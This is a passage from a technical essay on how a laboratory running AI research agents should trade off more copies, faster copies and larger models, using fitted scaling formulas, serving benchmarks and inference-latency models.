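| 8, without shared solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Three extra workers add 13 to 16 points at every stage. Another four add 3 points after three hours and essentially nothing later. The standard errors are between 3.4 and 3.9 points.

These scores give a rough λ if we treat running longer as equivalent to thinking faster. Four workers reach in 3 hours the score that one worker reaches in 24, so four times the workers replace eight times the time. This gives a λ of 1.5, though one standard error either way allows anything from 1 to 2. Going from four workers to eight, the same method gives about 0.6 at 3 hours and about 0.2 at 24 hours. These estimates are calculated from the published averages, with interpolation between the measured times, and their errors are large, but they fit a λ that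 starts high and falls quickly.

A λ above 1 means that a team accomplishes more than its members would one after another. Hambardzumyan and colleagues find the same thing when they compare runs with equal GPU-hours (the number of graphics chips multiplied by the hours each one runs). Eight workers start slightly behind a single worker because they spend their first hours building a varied collection, but they are 3.1 points ahead at 24 GPU-hours and 7.5 ahead at 144. According to the paper, a lone worker gets stuck refining one family of solutions, while a group maintains several.

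The last row of the table comes close to measuring parallelization technology. After 72 hours, a single worker reaches 63.5, eight workers that start every attempt from scratch reach 65.2, and eight workers with the shared collection reach 76.0. Almost all the benefit of the seven extra workers therefore depends on how the system combines their work.

All these figures probably overstate λ for a laboratory with a fixed stock of experiment compute. Each AIRA2 worker has its own GPU, so eight workers can also train eight times as many models as one. On the heavier contests, an agent that waits for every training run can test only 1 to 20 candidates a day, and extra GPUs would help it even if extra thinking didn't. Kaggle contests are also a relatively easy kind of research, because they have a clear score and their winning solutions are often public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that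 longer searches may, in part, raise the chance that a model recalls one of these solutions.

### A theorem with a balanced answer

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ask how to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours between workers and running time. They describe the percentile score P with the formula

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

Here t is the running time in hours and N is the number of workers. The constants α, γ and β are fitted to the results and are unrelated to the exponents with the same letters elsewhere in the theory. P always increases with g, so the best split maximizes the product of the two logarithms, subject to N · t = C.

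The proof is short. Write x for βN and y for γt. The product xy equals βγC however the laboratory splits its hours, so raising x by one percent lowers y by one percent. At the best split, the gain from the first change must equal the loss from the second, which requires

((1 + x)/x) · log(1 + x) = ((1 + y)/y) · log(1 + y)

Both sides are the same function, once of x and once of y, and that function always increases. It can take equal values only if x = y. Hence βN = γt, and with t = C/N this gives

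N* = √(γC/β) and t* = √(βC/γ)

Both quantities grow with the square root of the budget. Four times the GPU-hours call for twice the workers and twice the running time.

The budget here is a product, as it is for copies and speed, but the best split balances workers and time because the elasticities fall. The elasticity of log(1 + x) is close to 1 when x is small and declines toward zero as x grows. Adding one percent more workers therefore helps more than adding one percent more time when workers are few, and less when they are many.

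The published fit for Gemini 3.0 has γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. The next table shows predictions calculated from these values, using the formula with base-10 logarithms, for a budget of 192 GPU-hours, which eight workers use in a day.

| Workers | Hours each | Predicted percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 48 | 72.8 |
| 10 | 19.2 | 73.8 |
| 24 | 8 | 73.0 |
| 48 | 4 | 71.0 |

The best choice is ten workers, but anything from four to 24 is within about a point of it.

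The exact optimum is less reliable than the overall shape. The experiments stopped at eight workers, so the lower rows are extrapolations. The formula also predicts that going from four workers to eight adds about 4 points after 24 hours, but the measured gain was 0.6. It fits the results well overall, with an R² of 0.98, but it appears to overestimate how much the last four workers add. If so, the true optimum is lower.

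The best number of workers also depends on the model. For the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β at its old value, because they assumed it describes how the system organizes its workers, and refitted the other two constants to runs with one and two workers. The refitted formula predicted the scores of eight-worker runs with a typical error of 3.6 points. The new γ is 0.481, and with it the formula's optimum for 192 GPU-hours is four workers instead of ten.

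The theorem is about running time, not serial speed, so it doesn't directly solve the laboratory's problem. A worker with twice as many hours can think for longer and also train more or larger models. Doubling a worker's thinking speed instead fits more thinking into the same hours, but its training runs take as long as before. Time and speed would be interchangeable only if experiments sped up along with thought. In that case, with a = 1, the theorem would imply a balance, whereas constant exponents imply putting everything into speed. Part of that difference comes from the contests, because late gains are hard to get on a problem that is already nearly solved. A research program that can move on to new problems would not run out of improvements in the same way.

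### Speed on easy problems, little help on hard ones

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about large numbers of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that extra agents mainly solve problems faster, and that their contribution to harder problems fades very quickly and may stop altogether. He also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Taken at face value, those figures give an elasticity of experiments with respect to tokens of about 0.1. They don't measure λ, because the extra tokens may have gone into longer reasoning instead of more copies, and the number of experiments is a poor gauge of how much researchers learn from them.

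Large groups of agents have also succeeded on hard problems. Many observers credit a swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. We can't estimate λ from that success either without a matching attempt by a much smaller group. The AIRA2 results are partly consistent with Naam's distinction, since eight workers were ahead of four early on but not by the end.

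Trammell proposes a cleaner test in which larger and larger groups of agents work for a fixed period on one well-defined problem, such as training the small open-source language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Fixing the period would separate overlap between agents from the rising difficulty of new ideas, which the historical growth data mix together. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the ceiling moves. A laboratory could use the resulting λ to divide its inference compute only if the test also held the compute for experiments constant as the number of agents grew.

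## How fast should each copy run?

For a model of fixed size, a lab should raise the speed of its copies until the compute exponent a reaches 1/λ. The simple budget assumes that a is 1 at every speed. On real hardware, a starts near 1 and rises with speed, because chips spend more of their time waiting when each copy runs faster.

### Sharing one fetch among many copies

To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic circuits. Every copy uses the same parameters, so the chip can fetch them once and calculate the next token for many copies. Engineers call such a group a batch.

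*How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (Steinhardt, 2022) works through a small example on an Nvidia A100 chip. The model takes up half a gigabyte. Fetching it from memory takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic for one copy takes 1.6 microseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are busy only 0.5% of the time. With 256 copies in the batch, fetching takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic takes 400. Each token then takes 400 microseconds instead of 330, but the chip produces 256 tokens at once instead of one.

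Once a chip spends longer on arithmetic than on fetching the model, a bigger batch only slows every copy down. By Erdil's formula, an H100 working with 16-bit numbers reaches that point at about 300 copies. In theory, a smaller batch doesn't help either, because the chip still has to fetch the whole model and the remaining copies run no faster.

In practice the change is gradual. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) measured a compressed model of about 70 billion parameters on one chip. The speeds below are for the slowest 5% of requests. The last two columns apply L = N^λ · s to these speeds.

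| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total | L at λ = 0.5 | L at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 57 | 30 | 40 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 93 | 34 | 52 |
| 16 | 7.7 | 128 | 31 | 53 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 121 | 26 | 49 |

Going from 16 copies to 8 doubles the compute per copy and raises speed by 58%, so a is about 1.5. From 8 copies to 4, a is 3.3, and from 4 to 1 it is 11. A lab with a λ of 0.5 should run 8 copies on this chip. Running 16 copies gives the highest total output, and is very slightly better than running 8 if λ is 0.7.

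A single copy on one chip can't run faster than the chip can read the model from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this limit at a few tens of tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, even with the fastest GPU memory. To go faster, the lab has to split the model across several chips, so that each one reads only part of it.

### Eight times the chips for four times the speed

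At first, spreading a copy across more chips raises its speed in proportion to the compute used, so a equals 1. In Steinhardt's example, using four chips instead of one cuts the time per layer from 25 microseconds to about 6.

This stops once the pieces get too small to keep the chips busy. Suppose each chip holds a square block of a matrix, and the laboratory halves both the side of the block and the size of the batch. It needs four times as many chips to hold the matrix, and two such sets to serve the same number of copies, so it uses eight times as many chips in total. Each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic, but the data it reads from memory and exchanges with other chips falls only to a quarter, and these transfers now limit the speed. Each copy therefore runs four times as fast, and the fraction of time the chips spend on arithmetic halves.

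Eight times the compute for four times the speed gives

a = ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5

The break-even value, 1/λ, is 1.67 at λ = 0.6 and 1.43 at λ = 0.7, so compute is better spent on speed at λ = 0.6 and on copies at λ = 0.7. The two are equally good at λ = 2/3, which is in the middle of the range researchers use. The choice doesn't matter very much, though. With the number of chips fixed, a fourfold speed-up increases labor by 15% at λ = 0.6 and reduces it by 7% at λ = 0.7.

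The rule does not hold at every speed. If it did, a laboratory with a λ below 2/3 should repeat the step indefinitely, and Erdil asks why, in that case, nobody serves language models at much higher speeds. Steinhardt had already noted that each matrix multiplication involves a delay of a microsecond or two that splitting cannot remove. In Erdil's analysis, speed is limited mainly because this delay grows with the number of chips.

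### A limit on speed

Erdil's simple model has two terms. For a group of n chips that together run one batch, the time to produce a token is

T = c · (√n − 1) + M/n

One chip would need time M to read the whole model, so n chips reading at once need M/n. The other term is the time the chips spend communicating. After each multiplication, they have to add up their partial results by passing them around a ring. Because the matrices are cut along both dimensions, a ring contains about √n chips, and messages take longer to go around a larger ring. The constant c combines the delay between neighboring chips, which Erdil takes to be one microsecond, with the number of layers and the four exchanges in each layer.

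For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, these assumptions make M about 42 milliseconds on H100 chips and c about 0.64. Adding chips speeds up each copy when it has few, because reading takes most of the time, but slows it down when it has many, because communication then takes most of the time. A copy runs fastest on 26 chips, at 234 tokens per second, or roughly 18 times human speed, and a larger budget can't make it faster on this hardware.

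Each token uses chip time equal to n · T divided by the batch size. In this model the best batch size is the same for every n, so chip time per token is proportional to n · T. If communication took no time, n · T would equal M, the minimum. At the fastest setting, one more chip would save as much reading time as it adds in communication time. Reading time falls as 1/n and communication time rises as √n, so this happens when communication takes twice as long as reading. The chips then spend two thirds of their time communicating, and each token uses about three times the minimum chip time.

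By the same formula, when n is large, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to c^(2/3) · M^(1/3). Halving the communication delay therefore raises the top speed by 59%, while doubling memory bandwidth raises it by only 26%. Chip makers have nonetheless been improving bandwidth, the less useful of the two. According to *InferenceX Articles* (2026), by the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth per chip grows two- to threefold with each generation, but the delay before data starts to arrive from memory has not improved.

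### The best speed on this frontier

Erdil did not apply the model to research labor, but doing so takes only a few lines. The derivation below keeps model size fixed, sets μ to 1 and, as Erdil does for large groups of chips, ignores the small correction of −1 in the communication term.

Let n* be the number of chips that gives the highest speed, and let

y = (n/n*)^1.5

Then y is 0 for very slow copies and 1 at top speed. Communication takes 2y times as long as reading, which gives

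cost per token = (1 + 2y) times the minimum

speed = 3y^(2/3) / (1 + 2y) of the maximum

Since the batch size stays the same, using one percent more chips per group means one percent fewer copies, which costs λ percent of labor. It also raises speed by (1 − y)/(1 + 2y) percent. At the best setting the two are equal, so

y = (1 − λ)/(1 + 2λ)

and the cost per token is 3/(1 + 2λ) times the minimum. This is the earlier rule that a should equal 1/λ, because on this frontier a is (1 + 2y)/(1 − y). That expression is 1 for slow copies and grows without limit as they approach top speed.

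| λ | Cost per token (times the minimum) | Speed (share of the maximum) | Copies, compared with running at top speed | Labor gained over running at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 87% | 2.1 times | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 79% | 2.5 times | 26% |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 71% | 3.1 times | 40% |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 60% | 4 times | 58% |

The best speed is always below the maximum, because the last few percent of speed require a great many chips. Even at λ = 0.4, giving up 13% of the maximum speed frees enough compute to double the number of copies. But the best speed in every row is well above half the maximum, so on this frontier the uncertainty about λ hardly affects the best speed.

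The approximation is good enough here. With the −1 restored, the best setting for Llama 3 70B at λ = 0.5 is 11 or 12 chips and 191 tokens per second. That is 81% of the maximum speed at 1.41 times the minimum cost, compared with 79% and 1.50 times under the approximation.

Running copies too fast can waste more labor than running them too slowly. At λ = 0.6, a laboratory that runs its copies at half the best speed loses about 13% of its labor, while one that runs them at top speed, only 42% above the best, loses 28%.

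The budget K does not appear in the solution, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should run ten times as many copies at the same speed, as long as λ stays the same. If λ falls as the number of copies grows, the best speed rises with the budget, but only toward a fixed maximum. After that, the laboratory can use additional chips only for more copies or a larger model.

### Network bandwidth and long contexts

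Erdil calls the threefold cost at top speed unrealistic. It comes from assuming that the network can carry any amount of data, so only the delay matters. In Erdil's full model, messages also take time in proportion to their size, which grows with the batch, so a laboratory that wants fast tokens has to use smaller batches. Fewer copies then share each fetch of the parameters, and the cost per token can rise far more than threefold.

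The full model also has longer fixed delays. Each exchange between chips takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and starting each calculation takes about 4 microseconds. Llama 3 70B needs 320 of each for one pass through its layers. These delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per pass, not counting the time chips spend reading data and calculating, which limits a copy to about 290 passes per second.

How much this lowers the best speed can be worked out from another part of Erdil's paper. Erdil assumes that customers choose the service with the highest value of

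speed^α / price per token

With N = K/(s × cost per token), maximizing the research formula s · N^λ is the same as maximizing the expression above with α = (1 − λ)/λ. Erdil needed an α of about 3 to match the speeds that companies offered, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.25. The results for individual models use an α of 4, which corresponds to a λ of 0.2.

With a λ that low, the best speed is about 95% of the maximum in the simple model but only 50% to 57% in the full model. The full model's best speeds are 107 tokens per second out of a possible 189 for Llama 3 70B, 61 out of 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 116 out of 215 for DeepSeek-V3. A higher λ would lower them further. The percentages in the table above are therefore too high for real hardware, although the way they change with λ should be similar.

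Long contexts change the frontier in a different way. Each copy keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the text it has read and written, and the chips have to read that cache for every new token. Unlike the parameters, the cache belongs to one copy. *RoofLang* (2026) expresses the memory traffic per token as

P/B + cache per copy

where P is the size of the parameters and B is the number of copies in the batch. A bigger batch shrinks only the first term.

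Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, needs a 36-gigabyte cache for a context of 100,000 tokens. The parameters take up about 244 gigabytes, so with more than seven copies in the batch, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters. At $2 an hour for an H100, the cache adds about $6 to the cost of a million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of that size, which makes it roughly six times cheaper to run slowly at this context length.

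SemiAnalysis is building a test from recorded sessions of coding agents, and the median request in it contains 140,000 tokens of input. AI researchers will probably have contexts of similar length. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000.

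A copy with a long context needs more compute at any speed, so the laboratory can run fewer copies, but this does not necessarily make speed a worse choice. If cache reads take up nearly all the time, giving each copy twice as many chips halves the reading time and wastes nothing, because the copies shared little of the reading to begin with. The exponent a then stays near 1 until communication delays become important. In Erdil's equations, long contexts reduce K and the top speed more than they reduce the appeal of speed over copies. But Erdil leaves out the extra messages needed to split a cache across chips, so the real a would be somewhat higher.

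### What serving tests show

Measurements from 2026 confirm that delay is the main obstacle to speed. In SemiAnalysis's example, an eight-chip server running GLM-5, a large open model, could produce about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user if memory bandwidth were the only limit. The fastest conventional setup in the firm's tests reached 256 tokens per second. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, another open model, and found a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. A rack of 72 chips would need only about 3 milliseconds to read all of Kimi K2.5, even at the 30% of rated bandwidth that the fit implies.

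Two sources give enough numbers to calculate a. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest total output of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on eight B200 chips at each speed, across many batch sizes and ways of dividing the model. The total was 20,939 tokens per second when each copy ran at 100 tokens per second, 13,074 at 125 and 8,522 at 150. SemiAnalysis reports that in one configuration, raising the speed per user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from 5,900 to 200.

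| Test | Speed per copy (tokens per second) | a | Faster copies are better if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 100 to 125 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 125 to 150 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| SemiAnalysis | 25 to 260 | 2.4 | 0.41 |

At most values of λ in use, Nemotron 3 Super should run at less than 100 tokens per second in this setup, or about seven times human speed. The SemiAnalysis figure of 2.4 for a is an average over a very wide range of speeds, and a probably rises from near 1 at the slow end to far above 2.4 at the fast end. At λ = 0.5, copies at 25 tokens per second do about 70% more research in total than copies at 260, but some speed in between is probably better than either. Dean's forecast for 2027 favors speed more, since its slowest and fastest settings imply an average a of 1.8 and a threshold of 0.56.

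Better software can move the whole frontier. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and discards any that fail, so the output quality doesn't change. Bercovich and colleagues used a version in which an extra component of the model makes the guesses. At 100 tokens per second per copy, it tripled the total output of Nemotron 3 Super, from 20,939 to 63,604. A copy that produces three tokens per pass needs only a third as many passes per second, so the laboratory can use much larger batches at the same speed. This lowers the value of a at 100 tokens per second and raises the best speed.

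Conventional software starts thousands of small calculations one after another, and the chips wait between them. TileRT, a program that SemiAnalysis tested in August 2026, reduces these delays by compiling the whole model into one program that keeps running. It reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200 chips, serving one user at a time. A conventional system on newer chips ran at 154 tokens per second and processed 1.5 times as many tokens per chip. Switching from the conventional system to TileRT makes each copy 2.2 times as fast but takes 3.3 times as many chips per copy, so a is only 1.5. At λ = 0.5, this would raise labor by about 20%, if the two kinds of chip count equally. Running the conventional system at a slower setting could still be better than both.

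SemiAnalysis also points out that a laboratory can switch ordinary GPUs between fast and slow service within hours, whereas a laboratory that buys specialized fast chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq fixes its share of fast capacity when it buys them. The flexibility of GPUs is valuable to a laboratory that doesn't know its λ. Several companies already sell faster tokens at premium prices, and after subtracting profit margins, we could use those prices as a rough check on these frontiers.

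Some of what companies now spend on speed does little for AI researchers. *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on how long a system can take to start its answer, which are set because a person is waiting. In 1,000 simulated agent sessions of ten rounds each, run on eight chips, the strictest limit cut total output by 15% with contexts of 8,000 tokens, 40% with 32,000 and 60% with 64,000, compared with no limits. An agent that writes hundreds of tokens per round gains little from producing the first one sooner, so a laboratory can drop these limits.

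Lian and colleagues argue that for large groups of agents, only total output matters. That is true if λ is 1. If copies duplicate each other's work, a laboratory should give up some total output to make each copy faster.

Speed also involves a tradeoff between fast reading and fast writing. *Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) compared ways of dividing a 14-billion-parameter model among eight chips. The model wrote fastest when all eight chips shared every layer. Giving each chip its own group of layers made the model take longer to write each token but finish reading its input sooner, and this arrangement became more attractive as inputs grew longer. A copy that reads long experiment logs and replies with short commands therefore needs a different setup from one that reasons at length.

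### When copies have to wait

All of these calculations set μ to 1. If part of the research cycle takes the same time however fast the copy thinks, Amdahl's law applies to speed as it does to the number of workers. Let w be the share of the cycle that a copy working at human speed spends waiting, for example for a training run to finish. At s times human speed, the cycle is shorter by a factor of

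S(s) = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a cycle takes ten days at human speed, including half a day of waiting, so w is 5%. At 19 times human speed, the nine and a half days of thinking shrink to half a day, so the cycle takes one day and the copy spends half of it waiting.

The speed exponent μ is the elasticity of S, and it has a simple meaning: it is the share of the cycle that the copy still spends thinking. In the example, μ is 0.95 at human speed and 0.5 at 19 times human speed. The laboratory should stop raising the speed when μ has fallen to aλ, which gives

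s = (1 − w)/w × (1 − aλ)/(aλ)

The table applies this formula with λ = 0.5.

| Waiting at human speed (w) | Best speed if a = 1 | Best speed if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times human | 33 times human |
| 5% | 19 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.3 |

With no waiting, the best speed in both columns would be the highest the hardware allows. A wait that takes up a twentieth of the cycle at human speed is enough to change that.

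The formula assumes that the chips reserved for a copy stand idle while it waits. A serving system can use them for other copies in the meantime, although the waiting copy's cache may still take up memory. A faster copy then spends more of its time using no compute at all, so the laboratory can afford more copies at any given speed. Repeating the derivation with compute counted only while copies think gives a different stopping point:

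μ = λ(a − 1)/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the laboratory should now stop increasing speed when μ reaches 0.5 instead of 0.75. The best speeds triple, to the values in the middle column. At a = 1, a faster copy uses no more compute for the same work, so the laboratory should always increase speed further.

If waiting takes 5% of the time, the best speed is then 19 times a human's, or about 250 tokens per second. That is close to the fastest conventional result in SemiAnalysis's tests. If waiting takes 20%, the best speed is four times a human's, or about 53 tokens per second, which ordinary chips can reach with large batches.

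## When is a larger model worth having fewer copies?

A larger model makes each copy more capable, but the same chips can run fewer copies of it, and each copy usually thinks more slowly. A laboratory choosing among models it has already trained can ignore the compute spent on training them. If it is deciding what size to train next, it also has to find the compute to train a larger model, or else train that model on less text. Most of the evidence is about choosing among already trained models, and it favors larger ones, at least over a limited range of sizes.

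### Models already trained

Suppose first that speed stays the same. With constant exponents, the larger model is then a better use of compute than more copies if γ is above bλ. If large models use the hardware as well as small ones do, b is 1 and the condition is simply

γ > λ

Doubling the model's size halves the number of copies, which lowers labor by 34% if λ = 0.6. Each remaining copy then has to do 52% more work to compensate, which is less than twice as much because the missing copies would have duplicated some of the others' work. The required increase is smaller if b is below 1. This can happen with mixture-of-experts models when size means total parameters, because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

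### Larger models are also slower

The chips have more parameters to read in a larger model, and they usually have more layers to work through, each of which adds communication delays. In Erdil's simple model, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to

(number of layers)^(2/3) × (number of parameters)^(1/3)

Designers usually make a large model both wider and deeper. If they scale width and depth together, the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, and the shortest time per token is proportional to

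m^(2/9) · m^(1/3) = m^(5/9)

The rest of the derivation is not Erdil's, and it depends on the cube-root assumption. For a given λ, the best speed is a fixed share of the maximum, and the compute per token is a fixed multiple of the minimum, which grows in proportion to m. A copy of the larger model therefore produces m^(−5/9) times as many tokens per second, each of which takes m times the compute. In total it uses m^(4/9) times as much compute as before, so the number of copies falls by that factor. Labor is then proportional to

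m^(γ − 5/9 − 4λ/9)

and the larger model is better if

γ > (5 + 4λ)/9

At λ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.82 instead of 0.6.

Under this assumption, a model eight times as large has twice as many layers. Its copies run 3.2 times more slowly, and the laboratory can run only 40% as many of them. Greater capability has to make up for a 5.5-fold loss of labor. If speed stayed the same and compute rose only in proportion to size, the loss would be 3.5-fold.

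The laboratory could keep the old speed, but only by spreading the model over so many chips that they would spend more of their time communicating. For a small increase in size, b would be 1.37 instead of 1, and 1.37 × 0.6 is again 0.82.

Erdil's full model suggests a milder speed penalty. It gives a maximum speed of 61 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B and 107 for Llama 3 70B. The larger model has 5.8 times as many parameters, so speed falls roughly as m^(−0.32). More generally, if speed falls as m^(−d), the threshold is λ + d(1 − λ).

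| λ | Threshold for γ if speed is unaffected | With the full model's slowdown (d = 0.32) | With the simple model's slowdown (d = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The third column assumes that the slowdown is the same for every λ and that compute per token still grows in proportion to size. A γ of 1 is enough in all of these cases.

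### Trading training compute for inference compute

There is little direct evidence on γ. Cunningham and colleagues found almost nothing that shows how research effort responds to capability. The closest substitute is research on how much inference compute a lab saves by training a better model.

In an essay on increasing returns to compute, Epoch AI derives a formula for this from two assumptions. Let T be the compute used to train a model, I the compute used to run it, and f(T, I) the output. The first assumption is that twice as much inference compute produces twice as much output from the same model, so f(T, I) = g(T) · I for some function g. The second is that a laboratory can cut training compute by a factor x and keep the same output if it raises inference compute by x^c:

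f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

This holds for any x, so we can set x equal to T. The right-hand side becomes f(1, I · T^c), which by the first assumption is g(1) · I · T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to

I · T^c

Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, a lab that doubles both its training and inference compute gets four times the output.

Because I is an amount of compute, the formula already accounts for the extra compute needed to run a larger model. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, and training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so T grows as m². At a fixed inference budget, output then grows as m^(2c), so the larger model is better for any c above zero.

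Some studies count tokens or copies instead of compute, which changes the threshold. Suppose one model has 100 times the training compute of another and is ten times as large. If the smaller model needs 100^c times as much inference compute to match the larger one, it needs 10 · 100^c times as many tokens, because each of its tokens takes a tenth of the compute. The exponent is therefore 0.5 higher when measured in tokens than in compute. With c measured in tokens, output at a fixed inference budget grows as m^(2c − 1), and the largest model the laboratory can train is the best choice if c is above 0.5.

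*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk nonprofit MIRI, compares two models on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One needs 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 1.6 million. (MIRI calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14, or 1.16 orders.) Measured in tokens, c is 1.16. If the better model has 3.2 times as many parameters (the square root of ten), c measured in compute is 0.66. Both figures are well above their thresholds.

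### From c to γ

Epoch AI's first assumption amounts to a λ of 1. To allow for duplicated work, we can treat the advantage of a larger model as an increase in the number of copies. One copy of a model m times as large then replaces m^(1 + 2c) copies of the reference model, which gives

γ = λ(1 + 2c)

With c = 1 and λ = 0.6, γ is 1.8, more than twice the threshold of 0.82. Even with the simple model's speed penalty, c only has to exceed 0.19 at λ = 0.6, 0.42 at λ = 0.4 and 0.65 at λ = 0.3. The formula may understate γ where a small model would make up for its weakness by thinking longer instead of making more attempts, because a longer chain of thought loses nothing to duplication.

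Epoch AI's earlier analysis of training and inference spending lists how far several techniques can trade training compute against inference compute, using Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates. The last two columns below add the c that each pair of figures implies and the corresponding γ at λ = 0.6, assuming T grows as m².

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest opposite change in inference compute | Implied c | Implied γ |
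|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 times | 5 times | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| Removing parameters after training (pruning) | about 10 times | about 10 times | 1 | 1.8 |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40 times | 40 times | 1 | 1.8 |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 1.45 | 2.3 |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 2 | 3.0 |

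The implied c is highest when the alternative to using a better model is making many attempts with a weaker one. A laboratory that can check answers with little compute may still prefer the weaker model if it has far more inference compute than training compute. But if it has already trained both models, it needs far fewer attempts with the stronger one.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that when Andy Jones tested a simple board game, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, so c was 1.18. For language models, the paper uses the rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute halves the compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability. That would make c equal to 1, but a footnote derives a value of 0.5. A model with half the parameters and half the training text takes a quarter of the compute to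 train, so a laboratory that uses better algorithms only to shrink its model needs a fourfold gain in training efficiency to halve the compute needed to run it.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range equivalent to a c of 1 to 2, but it relies on the same work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson. Although the estimates agree, they come from the same few experiments, none of which measured research.

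### How far the trade stretches

Most of these techniques cover only about one order of magnitude of training compute, which corresponds to a 3.2-fold difference in model size. Epoch AI finds that even combinations of techniques typically span only a few orders of magnitude, and three orders of magnitude correspond to a 32-fold difference in size. The evidence therefore supports a constant γ for models that differ in size by a factor of perhaps 3 to 30, but not for much larger gaps, such as the one between a model that fits on a phone and a laboratory's largest model.

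Epoch AI also explains why the trade must have a limit. If output kept rising faster than compute, a large enough laboratory could produce a token with less than one arithmetic operation, which is impossible. So for any kind of work, there must be a level of training beyond which more training helps little.

Small models already reach that level on easy work. In game search, the range over which the trade works suddenly shrinks to nothing as the model approaches perfect play. Much of an AI researcher's work may be easy in this way, such as checking whether a training run has crashed or converting a data file. Once a small model does such a task almost perfectly, γ for that task is close to zero, and the laboratory should leave it to the small model.

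Hard tasks favor fewer copies of a larger model. The post *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* illustrates the expected pattern with made-up data. At first, the length of task that a model can complete rises in proportion to the compute it uses, but then it levels off, and each further gain takes more compute than the last. As a small model approaches that plateau, c rises, and the model may be unable to complete some tasks with any amount of compute.

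### What one point of capability is worth

In the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, K · C^γ, the exponent applies to capability instead of model size, so we call it g here. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and define C as the exponential of that score. One more index point is therefore worth about as much as 100g percent more inference compute.

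They put g between 0.15 and 0.3, so one point is worth about 16% to 35% more inference compute. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If the two models take the same compute to run, then on these figures a laboratory would gain as much by switching to the newer one as by adding 16% to 35% more chips.

To get from index points to training compute, Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. Multiplying the two numbers gives

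g × 6.5 = 0.98 to 1.95

so effective labor is proportional to K · T^c with c between about 1 and 2. That agrees well with Epoch AI's value, but it has to, because Cunningham and colleagues derived g from the estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson. They divided a trade-off between training and inference by the slope of the index, and multiplying by the slope again just recovers the trade-off.

Surveys of researchers are a rough independent check on the range for g. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, one index point raises total research effort by g times the share of research spending that goes to inference. If that share were 10%, an invented figure, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 should have raised research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's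 own staff reported about fourfold. A fourfold gain would require an inference share of 29% to 58%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate and that the share is still low. The surveys therefore don't rule out their range for g, but nobody outside the laboratories knows the share well enough to narrow that range.

### Capability counted in copies

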